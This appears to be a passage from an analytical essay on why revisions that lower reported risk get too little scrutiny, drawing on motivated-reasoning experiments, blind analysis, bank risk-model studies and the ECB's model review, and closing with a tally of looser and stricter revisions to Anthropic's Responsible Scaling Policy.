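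Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate toward the value expected beforehand. Suppose that revisions typically change a VaR by about 10%, up or down, and that a new model's estimate of the change is uncertain by about 10%. If both follow bell curves, a reviewer should treat a reported cut of 50% as a cut of about 25% until more evidence arrives. The rule would also halve a surprising rise, because the adjustment depends on the size of the change, not its direction. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, tested a modern version on experiments that Meta had selected for launch. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the starting expectations. A bank with hundreds of models could take them from past revisions, but an AI developer has far fewer to draw on.

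### When risk-lowering changes deserve more checking

*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) gives two good reasons not to aim for an average error of zero: errors in one direction may be less harmful than errors in the other, or harder to avoid. Criminal law, at least in its rhetoric, treats freeing ten guilty people as better than punishing one innocent person. Where neither reason applies, errors that fall mostly in one direction suggest that the decision-makers are serving themselves or avoiding work.

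Understating risk often does more harm than overstating it. A bank that overstates its risk misses some profitable trades, while one that understates it may lose its capital. An AI developer that overstates a danger delays a product and perhaps its benefits, but one that understates the danger could contribute to many deaths.

Suppose a bank has six days to check two changes, one that lowers reported risk and one that raises it. Both are equally likely to contain an error, and each day spent checking a change halves the chance that an error in it survives. An error that understates risk costs four times as much as one that overstates it. The bank minimizes its expected cost by spending four days on the risk-lowering change and two on the other. Spending three days on each would raise that cost by 25%. With the four-two split, more errors that overstate risk survive than errors that understate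 it, so reported risk will be slightly too high on average. Accountants have long accepted a similar bias by requiring stronger proof of gains than of losses.

Extra checking can also mean a different burden of proof. Zhang and colleagues compare a developer who releases an update unless the data show harm with one who releases it only if the data show that any harm is within a set tolerance. In their example, the true decline is four times the tolerance and the data are noisy. The developer releases the update 56% of the time under the lenient rule and less than 0.1% of the time under the strict one. Noisier data make the lenient rule easier to pass, so a reviewer who follows it is more likely to approve a harmful change when the evidence is weak. JPMorgan's January approval, with its limited backtesting, resembled this situation.

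The strict rule also blocks good changes. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to small image-recognition models, it rejected every proposed update in ten runs because there were only about 36 test examples for each digit. In five of those runs, further training had improved average accuracy.

A bank could instead keep its estimates as accurate as possible and set a lower limit as a precaution, which would let everyone see how cautious it is being. But a lower limit protects against understated risk only if someone knows roughly how large the understatement is, and nobody has measured the errors that go undetected. The cost argument for checking changes that lower reported risk more closely therefore still holds, although it is weaker if the limit already includes a generous margin.

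### Limits of the model

The formula counts only errors, so a correct change that lowers reported risk does not add to the bias. It also assumes that the starting figure is right. If reported risk starts 20% too high and falls by 6% with each revision, it is almost exactly right after three revisions and too low after the fourth. The formula also leaves out false alarms, in which reviewers reject correct changes. Suppose 20 of 100 risk-lowering changes are wrong, and reviewers reject 90% of the wrong changes and 10% of the correct ones. They reject 18 wrong changes and eight correct ones, so nearly a third of their rejections keep reported risk too high.

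Errors may also be correlated, although the ten-revision calculation treats them as independent. In the extreme case, every revision at a bank repeats the same error and reviewers treat it the same way each time. Of 100 such banks, 60 would end with the right figure, 35 with about a tenth of it and five with six times the right figure, so the average would be a poor guide to any one bank. In repeated testing, by contrast, correlation reduces the gain from choosing the lowest score, because five versions that share most of their questions will give similar scores. But averaging the scores also helps less, because an error in the shared questions affects all five.

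Supervisors also have a limited budget for checking, and they know less about banks' models than the banks do. Colliard (2019), in *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation*, models a supervisor who can audit a bank's risk models at a cost. To save on audits, the supervisor makes capital requirements less sensitive to reported risk than would otherwise be ideal, so banks gain less from a model that understates risk. An earlier version of the paper, Colliard (2015), also finds that penalizing banks that reported low risk and then suffered abnormal losses works well. This reduces the need to catch every error in advance, but the penalty must be adjusted when the uncertainty is about rare, extreme losses, since a flawed model can go unpunished for years before such a loss occurs.

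## Experiments: how people check welcome and unwelcome results

One-sided checking lowers reported risk further when reviewers are much more likely to catch errors that raise the figure than errors that lower it. Psychologists have measured similar differences in the laboratory. They give one group evidence for something its members would like to believe and another group evidence for something they would rather not believe, then compare how hard each group checks it.

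### A saliva test and a card puzzle

In one of the best-known experiments, published in 1992, Peter Ditto and David Lopez told participants that they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each participant put a drop of saliva on a test strip and waited, as Decision Science News describes in *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*. Half believed that an unchanged colour meant good health, and the other half believed that it meant they had the deficiency. The strips were ordinary paper, so none of them changed colour. Participants who took this as bad news needed longer to accept the result and repeated the test more often.

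In another of their experiments, participants judged a student by turning over cards with information about him. According to Decision Science News, those who liked him kept turning cards in search of something nice to say, while those who disliked him soon stopped. An AI developer who revises a test until the score is acceptable also stops once the result is welcome.

The saliva test measured effort, but the test paper contained no information, so extra effort could not uncover anything. *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task* (Dawson, Gilovich and Regan, 2002) measured whether people who dislike a claim are also better at testing it. It used a logic puzzle that only about 20% of people in a typical study get right. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to pick only the cards that can test the rule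 that every card with a vowel also has an even number. The answer is E and 7, because an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Many people overlook the 7 and pick the 4, which cannot break the rule whatever is behind it.

In the first experiment, a questionnaire classed each of 44 Cornell students as having either strong, changeable emotions or steadier ones. The students then tested a rule using four cards, each representing a person from a supposed study of monks and rabbis. For some students, the rule was that everyone with strong emotions had died early. For others, it was that everyone with steady emotions had died early. Of the 24 students whose own type the rule linked to early death, 11 picked the right cards (46%), compared with 2 of the other 20 (10%).

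In the second experiment, 80 students tested stereotypes such as "all women are bad drivers". The table shows how many picked the right cards.

| Stereotype | About the student's own group | About another group |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 52% of 31 students | 16% of 25 |
| Positive | 14% of 14 | 20% of 10 |

An unpleasant claim about other people did not improve anyone's reasoning. Students did better only when the claim threatened them.

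The samples are small, so the 95% confidence intervals for the difference between threatened and unthreatened students are wide, at about 12 to 60 percentage points in the first experiment and about 15 to 56 in the second. If reviewers of risk models had a gap of 35 points and the typical error was 20%, the formula for one-sided checking would give a bias of 3.5% per revision. This is only a rough illustration, because picking a card is very different from finding a wrong divisor in a spreadsheet.

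The threatened students reasoned well, while the others did about as badly as people usually do on this puzzle. Students were therefore careless with everything that did not threaten them, rather than unusually careless with good news. If reviewers behave the same way, a bank could make its checking more even by persuading traders to accept high VaR figures calmly, but the checking would get worse overall. A useful remedy has to increase scrutiny of the welcome figures.

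The second experiment doesn't fully separate disliking a rule from knowing it is false. A woman who drives well already knows one exception to the rule about women drivers, so she may look for exceptions because she knows the rule is false. Dawson and colleagues showed that familiarity with the group was not enough to explain the result, since students did no better on flattering stereotypes about themselves, but people may also have less reason to doubt those. The first experiment is harder to explain this way because no student knew when they would die. A later study, *The Wished-For Always Wins Until the Winner Was Inevitable All Along*, used a similar puzzle with claims about the 2012 US presidential election. It found that the results depended on the participants' ideology, which candidate the claim favoured and whether they took the test before or after the vote.

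### Larger studies of political evidence

*At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto and colleagues, 2018) combined 51 experiments in which people judged closely matched information that either suited or contradicted their politics. People judged the welcome information more favourably, with an average correlation of 0.245, and the effect was almost the same for liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255). This is a moderate effect of about half a standard deviation. If the judgements follow bell curves, a random person who sees the welcome version will judge it more favourably than a random person who sees the unwelcome version about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The experiments measured opinions about the information, and a harsh opinion does not prove that anyone checked it carefully.

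*Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases* (Celniker, 2022) tested more directly whether a result changes how people judge the method behind it. In four experiments, 4,010 participants were randomly assigned to rate a study's methods before or after they learned its result. The first experiment used a study of murder rates in ten pairs of neighbouring American states. In eight of the pairs, the state with the death penalty had the lower rate. Participants rated the sample size, the choice of data and other details from 1 to 7.

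Among those who already knew the result, each extra point of support for the death penalty (also on a seven-point scale) was associated with a rating 0.26 points higher, a difference of about a point and a half between the strongest opponents and the strongest supporters. Support made almost no difference among those who rated the methods first. The second experiment used a study in which trigger warnings (notices that upsetting material follows) failed to reduce anxiety. The effect there was half as large, at 0.13 points per point of support.

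Across the four experiments, people who disliked a result lowered their ratings of the study much more than people who liked a result raised theirs. Celniker treats the ratings from people who didn't know the result as the impartial standard, but those ratings may have been too generous. Ten pairs of states is a small sample, and comparing states cannot show that the death penalty caused any difference between them. The opponents may have noticed real weaknesses that everybody else missed.

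People also respond to the quality of evidence. Martire and colleagues (2020) analysed seven studies and found that strong evidence persuaded people more than weak evidence did, whether or not they already endorsed the claim. Dawson and colleagues report that people who dislike a conclusion usually accept it if the evidence survives their scrutiny. A sound but unwelcome risk figure therefore has a good chance of passing a hostile check.

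### Surprise or dislike

People may check bad news more carefully simply because it surprises them. Most participants in the saliva experiment presumably thought they were healthy, and checking an unlikely result twice is sensible. If one person in 20 has a deficiency and the test is wrong 10% of the time in either direction, about two-thirds of the unfavourable results will be false alarms, while fewer than 1% of the favourable ones will be wrong. Even someone who has no preference about the result should therefore repeat the test only after an unfavourable one.

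Edwards and Smith (1996) attribute unequal scrutiny to people's tendency to accept arguments that fit their existing beliefs and examine those that don't. Druckman and McGrath (2019), in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, also doubt that wishes are needed to explain the data. They argue that the same data could equally come from people who want to be accurate but disagree about which evidence is credible.

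The two explanations have different implications for risk models. If reviewers check surprising results more closely, a VaR that halves should get about as much attention as one that doubles, and reported risk should not drift down unless the reviewers' expectations are too low. If they check unwelcome results more closely, reported risk will drift down. JPMorgan's reviewers did not check its halved VaR, even though the result was surprising as well as welcome.

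Surprise and dislike are hard to separate in an experiment because people who support a policy usually also expect it to work. Celniker and Ditto (2024), in *Of preferences and priors*, asked people both which result they wanted and which they expected. In the death penalty experiment the two answers correlated at 0.72, so relatively few people wanted one result and expected the other. In the two later experiments, wishes and expectations each had a separate effect, although most of their influence overlapped. Celniker and Ditto conclude from the four experiments that both bias people's ratings.

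This is good evidence that surprise isn't the whole explanation, but it depends on how well the questions measured what people expected. A single question about whether a policy works is a crude measure, and any expectation it misses can be mistaken for the effect of a wish. Dawson and colleagues avoided part of this problem in their first experiment by randomly assigning some students to face a threatening rule. But the threat may have made the rule less believable as well as less pleasant.

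In four studies reported in *Believe What You Will* (Jettinghoff, 2025), participants were willing to count anecdotes or a single non-expert's opinion as evidence when these favoured what they wanted to believe. Prior knowledge can justify doubts about a strong study that contradicts it, but it is a poorer reason to treat an anecdote as evidence. The results therefore suggest that people sometimes check welcome claims less than they normally check claims, which the card puzzle did not show.

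Jettinghoff also asked people whether they approved of letting goals other than accuracy influence their beliefs. Only those who approved of social and emotional bias showed signs of a self-serving bias. But even participants committed to judging by evidence accepted anecdotes selectively when they had a moral reason to. A validator who values accuracy might therefore resist pressure from a trader but still be too lenient toward a result that helps a cause they believe in.

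### Blind analysis

Physicists use blind analysis to keep surprise at a result, or a wish for a particular one, from influencing how they process the data. They decide on the processing before they can see the result. Part of that processing is discarding uninteresting data with selection rules called cuts. *Blind Analyses*, a set of lecture slides from the University of British Columbia, explains that if physicists can see the result change as they adjust a cut, they may choose a value that moves it in the direction they want, perhaps without realizing it.

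One common technique is to add a secret number to the result. Suppose the true result is 5.0 and the computer adds 2.3, so the analysts see 7.3. If they change a rule for selecting data and the figure rises to 7.5, they know the change raised the result by 0.2, but not whether it moved the result closer to the predicted value. They can still look for bugs and compare methods. Once they have agreed on the analysis, they subtract the secret number and report the result, whatever it is.

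Analysts searching for rare events often use a different technique. They hide the part of the data where the events would appear until they have used simulations and the neighbouring data to choose their cuts and estimate how many false signals to expect. Otherwise, they could loosen a cut to include one more promising event, or tighten it to remove an awkward one. *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* (Roodman, 2003) describes three kinds of blind analysis and the BABAR particle physics collaboration's experience with them.

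The evidence that blinding changes results in physics is fairly thin. *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics* (Klein and Roodman, 2005) refers to "at least circumstantial evidence" that experimenters' preconceptions affected past measurements. If published values change after physicists adopt blinding, better instruments could also be the cause. In 2015 Robert MacCoun, a law professor who studies bias, and Saul Perlmutter, a Nobel laureate in physics, urged biologists, psychologists and social scientists to adopt blinding. MacCoun told PsyPost that confirmation biases help explain why so many published findings fail when others repeat the work (*Blind analysis could reduce bias in social science biology research*). That is a reason to try blinding, but it doesn't measure blinding's effect.

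Celniker's experiments are stronger evidence that hiding a result changes people's judgement, though the participants were ordinary members of the public. People who rated the methods before seeing the results gave unwelcome studies better marks and generally found them more credible, but they changed their beliefs significantly more than the other participants in only one of the four experiments. A reviewer who rates a risk model's method before seeing the number it produces could still go back to an earlier opinion afterwards.

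A partial blind would still let reviewers of a risk model ask why a figure had halved. They would know that two models differ by a factor of two but not which one is new, so they would have to explain the difference before they knew whose interests it served. For this to work, the traders would have to stop emailing the reviewers about the change.

### Professional reviewers

Most of these participants were students or members of the public who judged something once and alone. Validators work with colleagues, follow written standards and usually have no personal stake in the figure. Their training may help, but expertise does not remove the problem. *Predecisional information distortion in physicians' diagnostic judgments* describes how doctors tend to read new information as supporting whichever diagnosis already seems most likely. It cites earlier studies that found similar distortion in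 other professionals, including auditors and salespeople (Russo and colleagues, 2000), and reports that the distortion appears to persist even when people are rewarded for accuracy. Doctors usually have no reason to want one diagnosis over another, so this is better evidence that expectations distort judgment than that wishes do.

In the card experiments, students who faced a nasty claim about someone else did no better than students who faced a pleasant one. Validators with no personal stake might similarly check high and low figures equally badly, in which case any unequal scrutiny would come from the traders. But validators might also come to share the traders' wishes if they work closely with them or are constantly asked when the model will be ready.

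Dawson and colleagues cite earlier studies in which telling people to look for violations of the rule improved results modestly, while offering money for the right answer helped little. In one experiment that combined such instructions with a hint that the company behind a drug might be disreputable, about 35% of participants solved the puzzle, compared with the usual 20% and with 46% and 52% of the threatened students. A validation department's job is to look for faults, but it may have no reason to suspect a model that everyone else likes.

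AI models now do much evaluation and review work, and findings that depend on people's hopes and fears may not apply to them. Researchers could easily adapt Celniker's design by asking a model to rate the same safety test with and without a result that suits its instructions or supports its own earlier work.

These experiments also lacked the second reviewers and written standards that formal review can add. A second reviewer may catch what the first one missed, or may assume that the first one was thorough. Written standards can require the same checks for every model, but somebody still decides how far to pursue a doubtful answer. MacCoun (1998) discusses the scientific norm of "organized skepticism", which requires the community to subject new findings to strict scrutiny through peer review, replication and the testing of rival hypotheses. That norm can correct individual bias if the reviewers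 want different results, but in a bank or an AI company, most of the people who see a new risk figure may want the same result.

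## Large samples: banks, credit ratings and clinical trials

If one-sided checking is common, many institutions should report too little risk, and the understatement should be largest where an institution gains most from a low figure. Large banks are a good place to test this because they calculate much of their required capital with their own models, and researchers can compare the models' estimates with the defaults and trading losses that followed.

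### Default estimates for the same borrowers

A bank that uses its own models for loans estimates each borrower's probability of default, the chance that the borrower will fail to pay its debts in the coming year. The bank uses the estimate to calculate its risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more, and must hold capital equal to a percentage of that total. At 8%, a bank that lowers its risk-weighted assets from €100 billion to €80 billion needs €6.4 billion of capital instead of €8 billion.

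A bank with low risk estimates may simply have safe customers. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, avoided this problem by studying syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly to one borrower. Banks with less capital gave the same borrowers lower risk estimates. The pattern held when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time, and was stronger for large, risky and opaque loans. In an earlier version of the paper, they found differences of up to one percentage point in a portfolio's average estimate, enough to improve a typical portfolio's capital ratio by as much as a third. Slides on the same research, *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, give the effect as a reduction of up to 20% in risk-weighted assets, which would improve the ratio by up to a quarter.

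Comparing banks' estimates cannot show which are right. If weaker banks put a borrower's chance of default at 1% and stronger banks put it at 2%, the stronger banks may be too cautious. But Plosser and Santos found that the weaker banks' estimates explained loan prices less well, which suggests that those estimates contained less information.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) studied individual loans in Germany, where banks began using their own models for capital requirements in 2007. It found that banks systematically underreported risk, and did so more when they had more to gain. In a working-paper version by Behn and colleagues, the banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point below actual default rates. If 2% of borrowers defaulted, the models would have predicted between 1% and 1.5%.

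In a research brief for the Cato Institute, Behn and colleagues compare loans to the same firm and find higher interest rates on the loans covered by banks' own models. This suggests that the banks knew these loans were riskier than the models implied. If so, some of the bias was deliberate, and more careful checking by honest reviewers would not have been enough to remove it. But the people who set interest rates may not be the people who build capital models, so lending staff may have known about risks that the modelers never checked.

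More recent data suggest the opposite. Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic backtesting of probability of default models with regulatory data*, used European Banking Authority (EBA) data on loans to small and medium-sized companies, collected from 2017 to 2024. On average, banks' estimates of the probability of default were 1.5 times the observed default rate. The median bank's ratio was about 1.7, but the lowest tenth of banks had ratios of about 0.5 or less.

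These estimates should match the average default rate over many years, including bad ones, so they should exceed the observed rate in good years. Casellina and colleagues therefore also ran formal tests. When they allowed for the fact that defaults tend to cluster, about 3% of the lending had estimates that were too low. A simpler test that treats defaults as independent gave 16.7%. Even on that test, correcting the low estimates would have reduced the banks' overall capital ratio by only about 0.1 percentage points.

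The tests checked only for estimates that were too low, because supervisors care most about those. European banks' average estimate was well above the default rate, but a reader who saw only the 16.7% figure might conclude that these banks understate risk.

The German and European results can both be right. The German study covers banks that had just started using the models, around the time of the financial crisis. The European data come from a later period of closer supervision. Casellina and colleagues think the share of low estimates has recently fallen because of better data and larger safety margins. Any general tendency to understate default risk therefore seems to depend on the rules and on who is checking.

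### Trading losses above VaR

VaR is easier to check than a default estimate because the bank can compare it with a gain or loss every day. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected VaR figures from some of the largest banks in the United States, Europe and Canada for 2002 to 2013. If a 99% VaR is correct, losses should exceed it an average of 0.63 times in a quarter of 63 trading days. The average in their main sample of 497 quarterly observations was 0.54, close to the expected rate, but it was 0.09 in 2002–2006, 1.52 in 2007–2009 and 0.15 in 2010–2013.

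Models built in good faith from recent data would produce a similar pattern. Begley and colleagues therefore examined whether the banks with the most to gain from reporting less risk had more losses above VaR. When a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more of these losses in the following quarter, an increase of about twice the sample average. The comparison controlled for lasting differences between banks and for events that affected all banks in a given quarter. VaR also responded less to past market volatility at banks with little capital, which suggests that these banks chose their volatility assumptions to get a lower figure.

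Begley and colleagues used a threshold in the rules to test whether some banks were just badly prepared for the crisis, and so lost capital and had poor models at the same time. A bank with up to four losses above VaR in a year faces no penalty. A fifth brings extra compliance costs and a higher capital requirement, but once the bank has paid those costs, it has less reason to avoid further losses above VaR. Banks just past the threshold had almost five times as many of these losses in the next quarter as banks just short of it.

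The quality of a bank's model is unlikely to change abruptly between the fourth loss and the fifth. However, large losses tend to cluster, so a bank with five is more likely to be in a period of large losses. Some of the fivefold gap would probably have appeared even if no bank had tried to understate its risk. The link between low capital and later losses is stronger evidence, because it remained when Begley and colleagues controlled for earlier losses above VaR.

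In *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008) found the opposite bias at Canada's six largest commercial banks. Across 7,354 trading days, losses should have exceeded a 99% VaR 74 times but did so only twice. They estimated that the banks overstated their risk by between 19% and 79%. Clustering is unlikely to explain the gap. Even if such losses always came in runs of ten days, the chance of two or fewer runs would be about 2%, assuming the runs were independent.

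Part of the gap may come from how banks measure losses. Frésard and Pérignon (2010) found that many American and international banks test their VaR against profits that include fees and gains from trading during the day, although VaR covers only the positions the bank already holds. If those positions lose $11 million against a VaR of $10 million, but the bank also earns $2 million in fees, it records a loss of $9 million, which appears to be within the VaR. A bank can therefore accept a faulty model. The Canadian banks may have overstated risk by less than it seems, and banks in other samples with such profit figures may have understated risk more than the counts suggest.

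### When caution pays

Pérignon and colleagues blame the Canadian overstatement partly on extreme caution and partly on the way banks combined the VaRs of different businesses. Suppose two trading desks each have a VaR of $10 million and their results are unrelated. If the results follow a bell curve, the desks' joint VaR is about $14 million, because they seldom have their worst days together. Adding the two VaRs gives $20 million, which is 41% too high.

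The Canadian banks published inflated VaRs for years, which is a problem for Kwak's argument that errors raising reported risk are soon noticed. Their traders may have had plenty of room under their limits, or their managers may have wanted a high figure.

The capital rules partly explain the appeal of reporting a high VaR. In the years that Begley and colleagues studied, the basic capital requirement for trading risk was VaR multiplied by 3. The multiplier rose in steps to 4 for a bank with ten or more losses above VaR in a year. If trading results follow a bell curve, a bank that reports a 99% VaR 25% below the correct figure will have about ten such losses a year. Its multiplier will then rise to 4, and because 4 × 0.75 is 3, its capital requirement will be the same as if it had reported the correct figure.

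A bolder bank could report half the correct VaR. It would have about 31 losses above VaR a year but would still need a third less capital (4 × 0.5 = 2, instead of 3), unless the supervisor banned the model. The penalty also comes only after the losses have accumulated. A bank with capital to spare therefore gives up little by being cautious, and it avoids the embarrassment and supervisory attention that follow repeated losses above VaR. A bank short of capital gains much more from a low figure, as Begley and colleagues found.

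### The changes that banks choose to make

Unlike these studies, *Banks' Next Top Model* (Sizova, 2022) examines individual model changes. Sizova searched the public reports of 17 American, Canadian and European banks from 2002 to 2019 and found 252 revisions to their trading-risk models. At least 146 of them, or 58%, implied lower capital requirements. The other 106 include changes that raised requirements and changes whose direction she could not determine.

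The reductions were also larger. At the 11 banks that published amounts, mostly from late 2013, model revisions that lowered requirements cut them by an average of more than $125 million in a quarter, while those that raised requirements added an average of just over $50 million. Only three of the 17 banks moved to stricter models more often than to looser ones.

Banks were less likely to change their models after poor results. Sizova estimates that each additional loss above VaR in the past year made a bank about 10 percentage points less likely to change its model, and 4 points less likely to adopt a stricter one. Banks would behave this way if they selected proposed changes for their effect on capital.

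But many of the old models' risk estimates were too high. Losses exceeded VaR only 0.38 times a quarter in Sizova's sample, compared with an expected 0.63, so the models were too cautious on average. Quarters in which a bank changed its model also had about 30% fewer losses above VaR than other quarters, which is evidence against the idea that most new models were careless attempts to lower the figure.

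The relationship reversed at banks that already had to hold extra capital because of past losses above VaR, where a change of model was associated with about four times as many such losses. These banks may have been under the most pressure to report less risk, or they may have faced the most turbulent markets.

Sizova's evidence on a 2013 American rule, which required large trading banks to report market risk in more detail, is more worrying. Afterwards, American banks reported about 35% less risk than other banks but had 50% more losses above VaR. Safer portfolios could explain the lower reported risk but not the additional losses. This suggests that the new models understated risk, although other changes in American banking at the time may have contributed.

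### The direction test

Suppose an outsider re-estimates the risk figures from 200 bank models. If the banks' errors are balanced, about 100 figures should go up and 100 down. If far more go up, the banks' reported risk was probably too low. The outsider can run this test without waiting for defaults or trading losses, but must be as willing to lower a figure as to raise it.

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, did a re-check of this size between 2016 and 2021. The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) reports more than 5,800 deficiencies from 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. The ECB estimated that its measures and the model changes it approved during the review would together raise risk-weighted assets by 12%, or about €275 billion. The median increase was 10%. In its press release, the ECB (2021) concluded that banks "held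 more risks than they previously estimated".

Some of the mistakes clearly lowered reported risk. Banks must calculate a long-run default rate by averaging the yearly rates. In the ECB's example, a growing bank has 500 borrowers in the first year, of whom 5% default, and 2,400 in the seventh year, of whom 2.3% default. The average of the seven yearly rates is 3.1%. Some banks instead divided all defaults by all borrowers, which gives 2.7% because years with more borrowers and lower default rates count for more. Lending often grows in good times, so this mistake tends to lower reported risk even if the person making it has no interest in the result. Finding more mistakes that lower reported risk than raise it therefore doesn't prove unequal scrutiny.

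The review was also a poor direction test because the ECB's main tool could only raise the figures. Three-quarters of its decisions contained a "limitation", such as an add-on or a minimum value, which a bank had to apply until it fixed the problem. *Severity over quantity. Drivers of supervisory capital add-ons in internal ratings-based models*, by Beyer and Kund, covers 267 inspections of credit models between 2014 and 2020 that ended in a limitation. It notes that a limitation can never lower risk-weighted assets, so a bank that overstated its risk did not get a matching reduction.

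A supervisor who corrects every low figure and no high ones will raise the total by about 0.4 standard deviations, even if the errors are balanced. The arithmetic is the same as for one-sided reviewers, with the sign reversed. Errors with a standard deviation of 30% would be enough to produce the ECB's 12%, and errors of that size are quite possible in models of rare events such as defaults by large companies.

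Supervisors have good reasons to lean this way. The public will blame them if a bank fails with too little capital, but few people will notice if a bank holds too much and lends less. The ECB also imposed limitations for uncertain estimates and weak risk management, and it used standard minimum values where nobody could reliably measure the effect of a model's flaws. That may be sensible, but it means some of the €275 billion is a safety margin rather than a correction.

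Other factors pushed the 12% down. Some banks improved their models before the inspectors arrived, and others withdrew requests for changes they realized would not meet the rules. The 12% excludes any effect of these steps. It does include approved model changes, which could lower risk-weighted assets. The review is reasonable evidence that many models understated risk, but the 12% is not a reliable estimate of how much. A better test would take a random sample of models and have inspectors publish their best estimate of every figure, high or low, before anyone decided on a safety margin.

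### A rating agency and heart trials

Researchers can rarely see both what a model produced and what people did with the result. Griffin and Tang (2012) could see both for the 916 collateralized debt obligations they studied in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* A collateralized debt obligation is a bundle of loans or bonds sold in slices. The safest slice gets the top rating, AAA, and loses money only after the slices below it have been wiped out. Sellers want this slice to be as large as possible because investors pay more for it, and the sellers also pay the rating agency.

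The agency often allowed a larger AAA slice than its model calculated, and the adjustment tended to be larger when the model's figure was smaller. This pattern alone proves little, because analysts with good outside information might also correct a model's most extreme results. But the most heavily adjusted securities later suffered more severe downgrades than the rest. If the adjustments had reflected real safety, those securities should have held up as well as the others.

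This is fairly direct evidence that people override unwelcome results more readily than welcome ones. But it comes from one agency and one kind of security before a historic crash, when the agency was competing for very profitable business. We also can't tell from the downgrades whether the analysts believed in their adjustments.

In medical trials, the welcome result is of a different kind, because researchers usually hope that a treatment will work. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, only two (8%) did. The change coincided with the introduction of a public register in which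 researchers had to name their main outcome in advance.

Without registration, researchers can measure several outcomes and emphasize the best one. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing beneficial on any single outcome, it has a 22% chance of doing so on at least one of ten unrelated outcomes. That is well below 57%, so such selection probably doesn't explain all the early successes.

The difference between the two groups of trials is too large to be chance, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 28 to 70 percentage points. Its cause is less certain, because ordinary heart treatment improved over the same decades, which made it harder for a new drug to add a benefit. Registration also began at the same time for everyone, so there was no comparison group of large unregistered trials. And registration differs from extra scrutiny in that it limits researchers' freedom to choose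 a result but doesn't require anyone to check the chosen analysis more carefully.

### What happened during the reviews

A bank might report low risk because a modeller biased the estimate downward, a manager submitted only the most favourable model, or a reviewer asked too few questions. The reported figures might look identical in all three cases. The bank studies support the first two explanations, especially at banks short of capital, but offer little evidence on the third because they have no data on how thoroughly reviewers checked each change.

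According to *A third of eurozone banks fall short on IRB model standards*, an article on the interim results of the ECB's review, six banks had no policy for model changes or no way to report important ones. In the ECB's final report, 60% of investigations into models of counterparty risk (the risk that the other side of a trade fails to pay) found serious problems with validation and governance. These findings show that review was often weak, but not that it was weaker for changes that lowered reported risk.

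Outside review of model changes is becoming less common in Europe. The EBA's *Final report on RTS on assessing materiality of IRB model changes* (2026) found that the number of major changes had strained supervisors and delayed improvements to models, so the EBA narrowed the definition of a major change. The ECB (2026) therefore expects substantially fewer changes to need its approval, and plans to concentrate on riskier models, such as those with unusual results. A model that estimates lower risk than its peers could still attract attention, but more changes will depend on the bank's own validators.

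Researchers could probably answer the question about scrutiny with the ECB's files. Beyer and Kund had access to records that list each deficiency and its severity, and they could separate the effect of a supervisor's add-on from the effect of the bank's own model change. They studied what drives the size of add-ons and found that the most severe deficiencies mattered, while the total number did not. A researcher with the same access could compare the days of inspection, deficiencies and rejections for applications that lowered capital requirements with those for applications that raised them. The comparison would need to match changes of similar size and complexity, because a large reduction may deserve more questions than a small increase.

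## The record of AI developers: changes to thresholds and commitments

Banks seldom publish changes to their internal limits, but AI developers publish many of theirs. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) ends with a log that lists every revision since 2023 and usually gives a reason. The revisions change a threshold, or what has to happen once a model crosses it, but not the model's test scores.

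### Anthropic's revisions since 2024

The table gives the main changes in each version.

| Version | Looser | Stricter | Reason for the looser change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 15 October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own no longer triggers stronger safeguards automatically | New threshold for speeding up AI research | The old trigger was too low to need those safeguards |
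| 2.1, 31 March 2025 | No duty to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for helping the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states | Needless complexity |
| 2.2, 14 May 2025 | A security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | None | The main threats do not depend on theft by employees |
| 3.0, 24 February 2026 | No commitment to pause alone | Regular risk reports, public safety goals, a new sabotage category | Pausing alone could let the least careful developers set the pace |
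| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | Narrower reading of the AI research threshold | None | Readers found the wording unclear |
| 3.2, 29 April 2026 | None | The oversight trust can demand outside review and must approve the reviewers | |
| 3.3, 26 May 2026 | Direction unclear | Direction unclear | |
| 3.4, 8 July 2026 | AI research threshold narrowed again; fewer staff see the full risk reports | Anthropic must disclose every redaction | The threshold was hard to define; the company had grown |

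Some of these labels are debatable. Anthropic calls version 3.1 a clarification. The old wording could have meant that AI doubled researchers' productivity or that it doubled the overall pace of AI progress. Anthropic chose the second, which is harder to reach because twice the research effort does not necessarily bring twice the progress. Version 3.4 added that a model does not cross the threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Version 3.3 rewrote the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to match the threat better, a reason that could justify either raising or lowering it.

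On this count, six of the eight revisions loosened something and five tightened something. Since 2025, the stricter changes have mostly added duties to report, disclose or accept review, while the looser ones have changed what counts as crossing a threshold or what the company must do when one is crossed. A simple count also gives the end of the pause commitment the same weight as a rule about redactions.

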